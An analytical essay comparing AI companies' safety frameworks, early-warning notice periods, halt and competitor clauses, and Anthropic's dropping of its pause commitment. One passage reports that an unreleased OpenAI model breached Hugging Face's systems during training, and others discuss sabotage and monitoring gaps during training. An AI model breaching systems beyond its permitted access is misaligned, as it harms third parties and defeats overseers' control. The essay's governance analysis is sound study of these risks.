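When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wrote in the system card that there was a substantial probability its next model would need stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards in May.

This warning was a forecast about the next model, not a score that had crossed a threshold. It was more useful than a standing alert because Anthropic's engineers knew which release they had to be ready for. It also meant the company risked being wrong in public.

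The biology section of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a broad set of tests. In one, people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon with a model's help. Others covered virology knowledge, attempts to evade DNA manufacturers' screening of orders, and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. Based on the combined results, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the level that requires ASL-3.

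Anthropic later called the decision precautionary. Because test results were improving, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model gave significant help to people with basic scientific training. The new deployment measures covered only certain tasks related to CBRN weapons, so most users would not notice them.

Three months would not have been enough to build all this from scratch. Anthropic had published its first requirements for this level of protection in September 2023, 20 months before it needed them, and had already had outsiders attack prototype filters to test them. The February warning came near the end of the preparation and mainly set a deadline for finishing it.

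The security measures were harder to finish. Only about a week before the release, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, then declared that it met the standard.

Under its policy at the time, Anthropic could not release a model that needed ASL-3 without meeting both the security and deployment standards. Anthropic could have made its argument for the change, that jailbreaks were a greater danger than theft, just as well a year earlier. Threat models do not usually change in the week before a launch, but the consequences of missing a requirement become very clear then.

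No outsider can tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier version. If it would have, the release did not depend on the amendment, and the company could have postponed the amendment. Otherwise, Anthropic made the amendment instead of delaying the release. Either way, it could have avoided the suspicion by publishing an assessment against both versions.

The order of events also fits the usual lead times. The filters were ready, and the company relaxed the security requirement, which takes longer to meet. A company with three months' notice should expect the same pressure to relax security, and the best protection is to settle the security standard well before the warning arrives.

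### OpenAI's advance notices

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, and treated it as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the designation as a precaution.

OpenAI gave only one month's notice, so it had very likely built the system already, and for outsiders the notice was closer to an announcement than a forecast. OpenAI had given a less prominent warning in February, writing in the system card for its deep research tool that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Counting from that warning, the notice was about five months.

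OpenAI took a similar approach to cyberattacks. In December 2025, it announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level. It said its models' success rate had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In February 2026, it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

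The notice was short because the score rose 49 percentage points in three months. At that rate, an alert set anywhere in the middle of the range gives a company weeks of notice rather than months. OpenAI sensibly assumed that any new model might qualify, so it did not need to predict which one would.

The safeguards spread beyond the most powerful systems. In the system card for *GPT-5.5 Instant*, part of its faster line of everyday models, OpenAI describes safeguards for both biology and cybersecurity.

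Reaching High also served as a warning for Critical, the level above. Six months after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had to pause work on Astra because the model may have crossed into Critical. A company with two critical levels should treat the lower one as an alert threshold for the higher one, even though OpenAI didn't design High for that purpose. When a model reaches the lower level, the company should already be building the safeguards for the higher one.

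### Notice compared with the time needed

Companies gave one, two, two, three and 17 months' notice, counting from the most recent warning before each crossing. The typical notice was about two months, which is enough time for a company to update its filters and perhaps verify a first group of trusted users, but not to redesign its data centres or complete the other slow parts of a security upgrade.

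Notice is short partly because companies usually report test results when they release a model. If one model crosses an alert threshold and the next reaches the critical level, the public gets only the time between the two launches as notice, which can be two or three months. A company could give longer notice by reporting results when it gets them.

The readiness of the companies' filters suggests that they knew earlier. In each case they had started work long before the formal warning. This reflects well on their planning, but it means the alert threshold played a smaller role than the frameworks give it. Most of their lead time came from forecasts and general preparation, and the alert confirmed that the deadline was near.

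The response plan in such a procedure should therefore assume about two months' notice, and the company should decide in advance which unfinished safeguards would delay a release.

### Companies that mark their own tests

In all these cases, the company had at least its misuse safeguards ready when it announced that a model might have reached the critical level. The warnings may have worked, or companies may have some choice about when to make that finding. "Cannot rule out" is a judgement, and a company loses little by conceding that a model might be dangerous if its safeguards are finished, but has a strong reason to find the evidence reassuring for one more release if they are late.

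Publication dates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Two cases are evidence against the second. OpenAI made its Critical finding for Astra when it was not ready, and had to pause work as a result. Google DeepMind admitted uncertainty about Deep Think only twelve weeks after saying that the critical level was unlikely to be reached soon. Anthropic's amendment is evidence for the second explanation, because the company changed the requirement rather than the finding.

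Outside testers provide a partial check. Google DeepMind's report on Argon includes independent testing for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For Gemini 3 Pro, the outside groups used their own methods, but Google chose the groups, gave them a similar earlier version of the model, and made the final determination itself. Such a group can find a danger that the company missed, but it can't easily establish that the company should have declared a threshold crossed two models ago.

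Public benchmarks do not clearly show when a model crossed the threshold either. Epoch AI found that most of the published multiple-choice tests related to biological risk had quickly saturated, with models starting below human experts in early 2023 and then clearly exceeding them on most of the tests. The crossing is hard to date from those tests because successive models all score close to the maximum. One exception was a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, but Gemini 3 Pro showed no significant change from earlier Gemini models on it, which would suggest that no crossing had occurred.

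The sample is also small and selective. It covers three companies, and only levels for which a company published both a warning and a crossing. If a developer released a model above a critical level without noticing, or noticed but didn't publish the fact, the case would not appear. The sample also excludes false alarms, so it can't be used to estimate how often a warning is not followed by a crossing.

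Companies could make future cases much easier to judge by publishing four dates for each model: when a test result first crossed the alert threshold, when staff began using the model, when the company decided it could not rule out the critical level, and when each required safeguard passed its test. These dates wouldn't help an attacker, and they would show whether the company was ready before the danger arrived or only later, in time for the announcement.

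## What the halt clauses say

A halt rule sets out what a company does when a model reaches a critical level before its safeguards are ready. Companies should expect this to happen, because they get about two months' notice and security work can take years. Most frameworks have some kind of halt rule, but the wording differs so much that one company could keep training a model that another would have to stop training.

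The commitment in a halt clause depends on what triggers the halt, what stops, who decides, which exceptions apply, what ends the halt, and who outside the company would learn of it. The table uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the last before version 3 replaced the policy's halt rule in February 2026. The last four rows use the companies' 2025 texts, and Meta has since replaced its framework.

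| Company | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | Exceptions | What ends the halt | Who outside would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (3.1) | A tracked or critical level, if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Release; for AI research and stealth levels, high-risk internal use too; further training only if security is inadequate | A "governance function" | Security that matches rivals' | A finding that the risk is acceptable | Governments, if Google sees a material risk to public safety |
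| OpenAI (2) | High or Critical level | Release at High; further development at Critical | The chief executive or a delegate | A rival with weaker safeguards | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | The public, at major releases |
| Anthropic (2.2) | A required safeguard standard the company has not met | Release; training of equally or more capable models if security falls short | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Equivalent interim measures; a rival with weaker safeguards | The missing standard is in place | The US government |
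| Meta | A catastrophic scenario that the model would uniquely enable | Development at the critical level, release at the high level | Senior leaders | Abilities available elsewhere do not count | Safeguards that reduce the risk | Readers of release documents |
| Microsoft | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and release | Executive officers or delegates | None specific to rivals | Better safeguards | Readers of release documents |
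| Amazon | A critical threshold without adequate safeguards | Release | Senior leaders | Help available from existing tools does not count | Adequate safeguards | Readers of release documents |
| xAI | A test score above a set limit | Release | Company staff responsible for the risk | Trusted parties may get fuller access | A score within the limit | Law enforcement, if a threat is imminent |

Microsoft's promise to halt is one of the broadest because it covers both development and release, but it is hard to test because it takes effect when Microsoft itself finds that it cannot manage a risk. xAI's promise is narrower but easier to check. xAI set a limit that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, so an outsider with the same questions could measure whether a model exceeded it.

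### How Google's hold weakened

In 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model passed the early-warning tests before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The additional protocols, which included writing more precise tests, would let the company avoid a hold. But either option had to ensure that no model would reach a critical level without appropriate security, or be deployed at that level without appropriate deployment mitigations.

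This version also placed the decision at the alert threshold, before the model was dangerous. That is the best time for a hold, because stopping then keeps the model below the critical level. If a company waits until the model has crossed that level, a hold can only keep it from becoming more dangerous.

In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that a response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". It had changed the first version's "would" to "may" and dropped the promised result. The clause also now applied only when "readily available" safeguards might be insufficient for the risk, rather than whenever the safeguards were not ready.

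Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework lists the conditions under which the company will consider a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment". It doesn't mention a hold, so readers have to infer that the company will stop if a model doesn't meet these conditions.

Google strengthened its check on release over the same period that it weakened its check on training. Version 2.0 required a review of the safety case only before general availability, meaning a public launch without significant restrictions. Version 3.1 requires one before external deployments in general and before high-risk internal use.

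A clause that uses "may" commits the company to nothing, so a list of conditions that a model can fail can also be better. The list is less useful if the conditions are easy to pass, and there are few conditions for training.

### The exemption for training and internal use

For a model at a misuse level, Google DeepMind requires deployment mitigations "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". The company reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the risk that its own staff will misuse it. Its illustrative measures in 2024 went further, with automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal use at one of the middle levels of deployment mitigation.

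The exemption has a sensible basis, since researchers need to work with a dangerous model to make it safer. It does not cover security, which remains a condition for further development.

Its weakness is that it assumes a model in training cannot do much harm unless someone steals or misuses it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use tools for long periods. OpenAI had counted its most advanced reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk workloads because they can combine strong capabilities with access to sensitive systems and networks.

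The framework's levels for AI research and stealth address harm by the model itself, but even these do not make deployment mitigations a condition of further development. No level therefore makes monitoring or containment during training a condition for continuing to train. Google says it applies mitigations throughout a model's life, including in training, and it may well do more than its conditions require, but an outsider could not hold the company to those extra measures.

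### OpenAI's two limits on development

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, limited what OpenAI could do with a model according to its "post-mitigation" score, which rated the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the score was medium or below, and develop it further only if the score was high or below. The limits also applied when OpenAI forecast that a model would exceed them, so a halt could begin before the model was dangerous. Work that made the model safer could continue during a halt.

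The scoring method made this limit weaker than it looks. OpenAI planned to run the same capability tests on the model before and after adding safeguards. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would score low on the second round, although anyone who stole it could train the refusals away. OpenAI had a separate security requirement to address theft, but a low score could still allow further training of a very capable model. In the second version of its framework, OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard.

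Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, ties its limits to the model's capabilities. At the High level for cyberattacks, it requires the usual safeguards and also protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the High level for AI self-improvement, it requires only security controls.

At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, so OpenAI must then meet that standard for whatever training it resumes. The halt clause alone would let training resume once the standard was written down, even if OpenAI had built none of the safeguards.

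OpenAI also lowered the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and raised it for biology. For cyberattacks, the 2023 definition required a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects. The 2025 definition requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model reaches it sooner. In biology, the 2023 version counted a model as Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known threat. The 2025 version reserves Critical for models that enable highly dangerous new threats or fully automate the work, so a model that let any untrained person make a known weapon would no longer trigger a halt in development.

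OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it had not done so when it announced its finding on Astra in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, whereas the framework uses the word "halt".

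OpenAI let some of Astra's training and testing go ahead in environments that met its new security standard. This is consistent with the framework if the company set the standard before the training resumed. OpenAI's account does not give the dates when it set the standard and when each workload restarted, so outsiders cannot confirm the order.

The condition for ending a halt is also vague. OpenAI must find that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a forum post on the second version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework generally does not state how much assurance the safeguards must give. Its writer concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". That goes a little far, since the Critical clause does require a stop. But the criticism is right about when the stop may end, because two honest reviewers could disagree by months on when the risk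 had become low enough.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had the simplest rule. The company would pause scaling its models, delay deploying them, or both, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the matching safety procedures. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

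Version 2, in October 2024, separated deployment safeguards from security safeguards. If a model needed the stricter deployment standard and Anthropic had not met it, the company would withhold the model or withdraw it from service. A pause in training depended only on security. Anthropic would not train a model as capable as one that needed the stricter security standard until that standard was in place. This division makes sense for misuse by other people, because theft is the main way they could misuse an unreleased model. Like Google's exemption, however, it leaves a gap for harm that the model itself might cause.

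Before pausing, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance and were quicker to install. The policy went further than most in what it provided for if those measures failed, and the last resort for security was to delete the model's weights.

Tying the pause to one standard made it precise, but changing the standard also changed when the pause applied. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4, it changed the conditions that would stop its training as well as those that would stop the release. A halt rule of this kind needs a limit on amendments, such as a delay of several months before a weaker standard takes effect.

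### Who decides, and who would know

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, who then decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership may decide without it. The board can reverse a decision, and this is the only check the document describes from anyone above the chief executive.

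OpenAI's guidance tends to discourage a halt. In 2023, the company described a pause as a "last resort", though a potentially necessary one, and in 2025 it asked its advisory group to keep recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That is reasonable for most safeguards but awkward for a halt, which is disruptive by design.

The first version had two provisions that would have helped. Independent auditors were to check the test scores, and OpenAI was to hold at least one safety drill a year to rehearse its response to a fast-moving emergency, including under commercial pressure. A company that has never rehearsed a halt will have to work out during one which jobs to stop and who can stop them. Under version 2, the drills have a lower priority, and OpenAI promises outside testing only where it considers such testing warranted and where it is "available and feasible".

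Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who approves a response plan. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might do so, while version 3.1 refers to the "appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

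Outsiders would usually learn of a halt only if the company chose to announce it, because most promises to publish apply when a model is released. A company that halts during training has not released the model, and neither has one that should have halted but kept training. In 2024, Google DeepMind was exploring whether to alert outside bodies as soon as a model met an evaluation threshold. This would have covered both cases, but its current framework does not promise such alerts.

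OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. If a company failed to make a halt it had committed to, its staff would be the most likely to reveal it. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendations, with limits for very sensitive information. It also has a procedure for reporting violations.

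### How competitor clauses work

A competitor clause lets a company lower or waive a safeguard when rivals have comparable models with weaker protection. OpenAI has the most detailed one. It applies if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements in that capability area, but only if it

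- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI gives its reason for the last condition, which is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

A second route has none of these conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a deployment are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployed models. The group can therefore judge OpenAI's safeguards sufficient partly because rivals' safeguards are weak, and it can do so in an ordinary review, without any formal adjustment or public notice.

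Google DeepMind similarly makes comparisons with other models part of its normal assessment. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept a lower security level than it recommends if its protections "match or exceed" those on other models with similar capabilities. It does not have to verify a rival's protections to any stated standard, announce that it has used the comparison, or do better than the rival.

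The security comparison has become easier to use. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind could lower its recommendation if a model was no more capable than widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This relied on evidence that similar models had been in use without apparent disaster. The corresponding passage of version 3.1 requires only that the other models have weaker security, not that they have a record of safety.

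Version 2.0 had a broader reservation in its introduction, where Google warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 3.1 replaces that warning with several specific reservations. It also leaves rivals out of the factors it lists for deployment mitigations at the AI research levels. That omission is sound, because another company's unsafe model does not make Google's own safer.

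A footnote in version 2 of Anthropic's framework also allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a critical level without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. It did not promise to stay ahead of the other developer.

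Meta's and Amazon's definitions have a similar effect. If a critical level counts only what a model adds to existing tools, a rival's release can keep the next model from reaching that level, so the company does not need to declare an exception.

### The argument from marginal risk

The argument for these clauses is that a filter on one model will not stop attackers who can already get the same help from another company's unprotected model. The filter will still refuse some legitimate users and delay useful work. A halt in those conditions has major drawbacks and may prevent very little harm.

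That reasoning is strongest when the rival has no protection, and it weakens quickly once the rival has some. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse AI for an attack, and the only capable model on the market has filters that stop 90% of them, so 100 get through. A second company then releases an equally capable model with equally good filters. If the two sets of filters fail independently and everyone tries both models, 190 people get through at least one, nearly twice as many as before.

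If the second company's filters stopped 98%, it would raise the total only to 118. In either case, the increase is smaller if the same jailbreaks work on both models, and a company that matched its rival would add nobody if the overlap were complete. So a company's claim that its safeguards are as good as a rival's is weak evidence of low marginal risk unless the company has tested how much the failures overlap.

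Security has the same problem, because if two companies have the same capability and guard it poorly, thieves have two chances to steal it. A thief who cannot get into one company may have a contact inside the other.

The comparison with a rival can also change over time. A rival that has published its weights cannot take the capability back, but one that runs its model as a service can repair its filters or withdraw the model a month later, leaving the company that lowered its standards in response with the weaker safeguards. None of these clauses requires a company to restore a safeguard when its rival improves, though a company that complied with OpenAI's third condition would have to strengthen its safeguards as its rival did.

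Critics usually object that competitor clauses let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Google's wording is especially open to this objection because it does not specify which other models count. If five other companies have similar models and four protect them well, Google can compare itself with the fifth.

### When two companies cite each other

The standard can fall even when no company is unusually careless. Suppose two companies, A and B, have frameworks that use Google's wording on security. Both frameworks recommend RAND level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, but both companies are at level 2+ and a year away from level 3.

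In March, A's model reaches the critical level. No other company has a comparable model for A to cite, and A finds its security inadequate and pauses training. In May, B's model reaches the same level. B finds that its security matches A's, judges it adequate and continues training. In June, A notices that B is training a comparable model at level 2+, judges its own security adequate too and resumes training.

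Each company has described the other accurately and followed its own framework. Company A's three-month pause did not improve security. Two models are now protected by security that both companies had considered too weak, and neither company has asked whether a thief could get past it.

OpenAI's conditions would keep this loop from starting, because two companies cannot each have more protective safeguards than the other. B could not use the clause in May, since its safeguards have to be more protective than A's and are only equal. A would be in the same position in June.

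A third company can still start a decline in safety requirements. If C trains a comparable model at level 1, A and B could both lower their requirements to something slightly better than C's. They would have to do so publicly and argue that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But a company that repeats this argument for several small reductions can end up far below its original requirement. It would be safer to measure every adjustment against the original requirement and have it expire after a few months unless the company justifies it again.

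All of this assumes that companies know how well their rivals protect their models. Companies do not publish exactly where they are on the RAND scale, so a company comparing its security with its rivals' is partly guessing, and it has an interest in underestimating theirs.

### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a company tests a model halfway through training and finds that it has reached the critical level for cyberattacks, but the required security will take another four months to put in place. At the growth rates estimated earlier, the company would give up a three- to fourfold rise in effective compute by stopping for those four months. It therefore has a strong reason to look for an interpretation of its framework that lets it continue.

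| Framework | Must training stop? | What could avoid or shorten the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | Only if Google finds its existing security inadequate | Security that matches a rival's, or another reason to call it adequate |
| OpenAI 2, model at Critical | Yes | Moving training to an environment that already meets the standard; the competitor clause |
| OpenAI 2, model at High | In effect yes, if the missing security is part of the High standard | The competitor clause |
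| Anthropic 2.2 | No, because it had no critical level for cyberattacks | Not needed |

Google might not have run the test, because its framework does not require a full assessment in mid-training. Once Google has the result, the security shortfall matters but the missing deployment mitigations do not, because the framework does not require them for further development. The recommended security level is 2+, and a model that lacks it passes only if Google "otherwise" judges its security adequate. Google can easily reach that judgement if a rival has a similar model with similar protection, and even if Google is first, it can rely on "mitigations already in place". Google has to stop training only if it rejects every such ground.

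The 2024 version of Google's framework would have been harder to avoid. In it, Google promised that models would not reach a critical level without appropriate security, and this model has reached one without it. The alternative to a hold was to develop more precise early-warning tests, but these would not help with a model that had already reached the level, so Google would have had to put development on hold.

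OpenAI's answer depends on whether the model has reached its High or Critical level, and a model at Google's critical level for cyberattacks might be only High at OpenAI. At High, OpenAI requires security controls during development, so it could not keep training without them and still comply, although the word "halt" does not appear. At Critical, OpenAI's framework explicitly requires a halt to training on the day of the finding, and OpenAI has to write the Critical standard if it has not already done so. It could then restart individual jobs as soon as a secure environment was ready for them, perhaps well before the four months were up.

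OpenAI worked through almost the same case in 2023. In its example, a better prompting technique leads the company to forecast that a model will pose a critical cybersecurity risk within six months, once it finishes training. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, and training stops until safeguards are in place, with an outside audit if qualified auditors are available. The security work takes four months, so the company could finish it two months before the model would have become dangerous. OpenAI's is the only one of these texts in which the early warning triggers the halt and leaves enough time to finish the security work.

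Anthropic's version 2.2 had the clearest rule for pausing training, but it would not have applied here because the policy set no level for cyber operations that required new safeguards. It listed them only as an area to investigate. The policy did set critical levels for CBRN weapons and AI research. If the same model had reached the CBRN level, Anthropic would have had to find interim measures as good as the missing security or stop training for the four months.

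## Can one company bind itself to stop?

Anthropic dropped its rule for pausing training when version 3 of its policy took effect on February 24, 2026. It no longer promises to stop whenever its safeguards fall behind its models, and the delays it still promises depend on what its rivals are doing. Whether this was a broken promise or a sensible correction depends largely on how overall risk changes when one careful company stops and the others continue.

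### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those industry-wide recommendations on its own.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current protections (ASL-3) | A strong argument that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
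| Helping expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
| Opportunities for an AI system to commit high-stakes sabotage | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the system will not do so |
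| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Security research, records of all critical development work, alignment tests, published reports | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, the company's own insiders and the AI itself |

The middle column mostly lists research projects, reports and protections that Anthropic already had. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the company has not lowered any existing protection. It did weaken its commitment to stronger ones later, such as RAND level 4 security, which is now only a recommendation to the industry.

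Version 3 also removed the lower of two thresholds for AI research. A model reached this threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised sabotage reports for its strongest models, so it still had to do some of this work. But it removed the threshold only two weeks after admitting that it was getting harder to show that its models had not reached it.

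Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promise. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". One goal was to develop an automated method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. The goals can therefore lead to real work, but Anthropic chose this one, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and missing it would not have stopped a release.

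The second document is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers released models and some internal ones, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic decides to proceed largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report. Anthropic can now report a high risk and continue, whereas under the old policy it was supposed to pause.

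### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which rivals' behaviour creates an obligation. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
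| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay development and deployment until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

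These promises don't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that all its rivals are safe, so it has not promised to delay in that case.

The first promise can also expire before the safeguards are ready. Suppose Anthropic leads by three months and needs nine months to finish its security. It would delay for three months and could then resume with six months of security work left.

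Anthropic made four more revisions by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, added that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances too, and would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The addition is informative, but it does not commit Anthropic to pausing in those circumstances.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also rewrote the definition of a highly capable model. The test in version 3.0 was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under version 3.1, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress is twice as fast as expected without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. The doubling refers to progress,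 not researchers' productivity. If a year's progress would normally multiply effective compute by 9, twice that progress would multiply it by 81.

Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons and the rules for updates between reports. Version 3.4 narrowed the AI research threshold. Suppose the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. Version 3.1 could have counted that as a doubling, but version 3.4 does not, because Anthropic sees no reason to expect steady progress to accelerate. That argument is reasonable as a forecast, but the threshold also decides when the first two promises apply, so narrowing it makes them apply later.

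In a filing of November 10, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded that this particular model had not met it, though with some uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already.

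If Anthropic expects such a model soon, the first half of its first condition may already hold. The second half requires clear evidence about rivals, whose best models may be unreleased. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Mowshowitz quotes Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying more bluntly that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models."

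The company also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Anthropic gives the example of biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Ambiguous results persuade few people, and Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act.

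This explains well why the thresholds failed as a public alarm, but it is a weaker reason to drop a commitment to pause. Anthropic had already shown in May 2025 that it could apply safeguards without being certain a model needed them, and it could have taken the same cautious approach to a halt.

Anthropic's other difficulty was that some safeguards are beyond any single company. It cites RAND's view that level 5 security is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. A promise to wait for level 5 could mean stopping for years. Anthropic could have defined its future standards loosely enough to meet them, but thought that would defeat their purpose. The argument that a single company can't provide the safeguards is convincing for level 5, but for level 4, which Anthropic also moved to its recommendations, the company would need to show that the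 work is impossible rather than just slow and expensive.

Williams and Freund add that the old rule discouraged Anthropic from declaring a threshold met. Anthropic's November announcement fits this account, since the company declared a threshold met before it had seen a model that met it. But the announcement isn't strong evidence, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose such things, and under version 3 the declaration did not require Anthropic to stop.

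Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3 but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They write that Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had retained the promise and honoured it, and that if it had retained the promise but used its competitor clause, it would have been tempted to call its added risk small even when it was not. They think it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks.

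Anthropic could, however, have taken a middle course by promising a pause of fixed length, say two months, whenever it reached a critical level without the recommended safeguards. At the long-run growth rate estimated earlier, a two-month pause would mean forgoing about a 1.7-fold rise in effective compute. A company could plan for that loss, and outsiders could easily check whether it had kept the promise. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

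### The case against

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the most detailed case that Anthropic had broken its word, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi, 2026). He objects that people had relied on the company's promise to pause, and that Anthropic had let them. He doesn't argue that the company should pause simply because it once said it would, and he thinks it was right to announce the change before breaking the promise in practice.

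He has good evidence for this. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers version 3, conceded that the company's early text and many of its employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

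Some of that reliance was harmful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to make the case for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disagreed about regulation, saying the company had meant its voluntary rules to show lawmakers what could work. Neither account is easy to prove, but people who chose an employer or a policy position because of the promise cannot easily reverse that choice.

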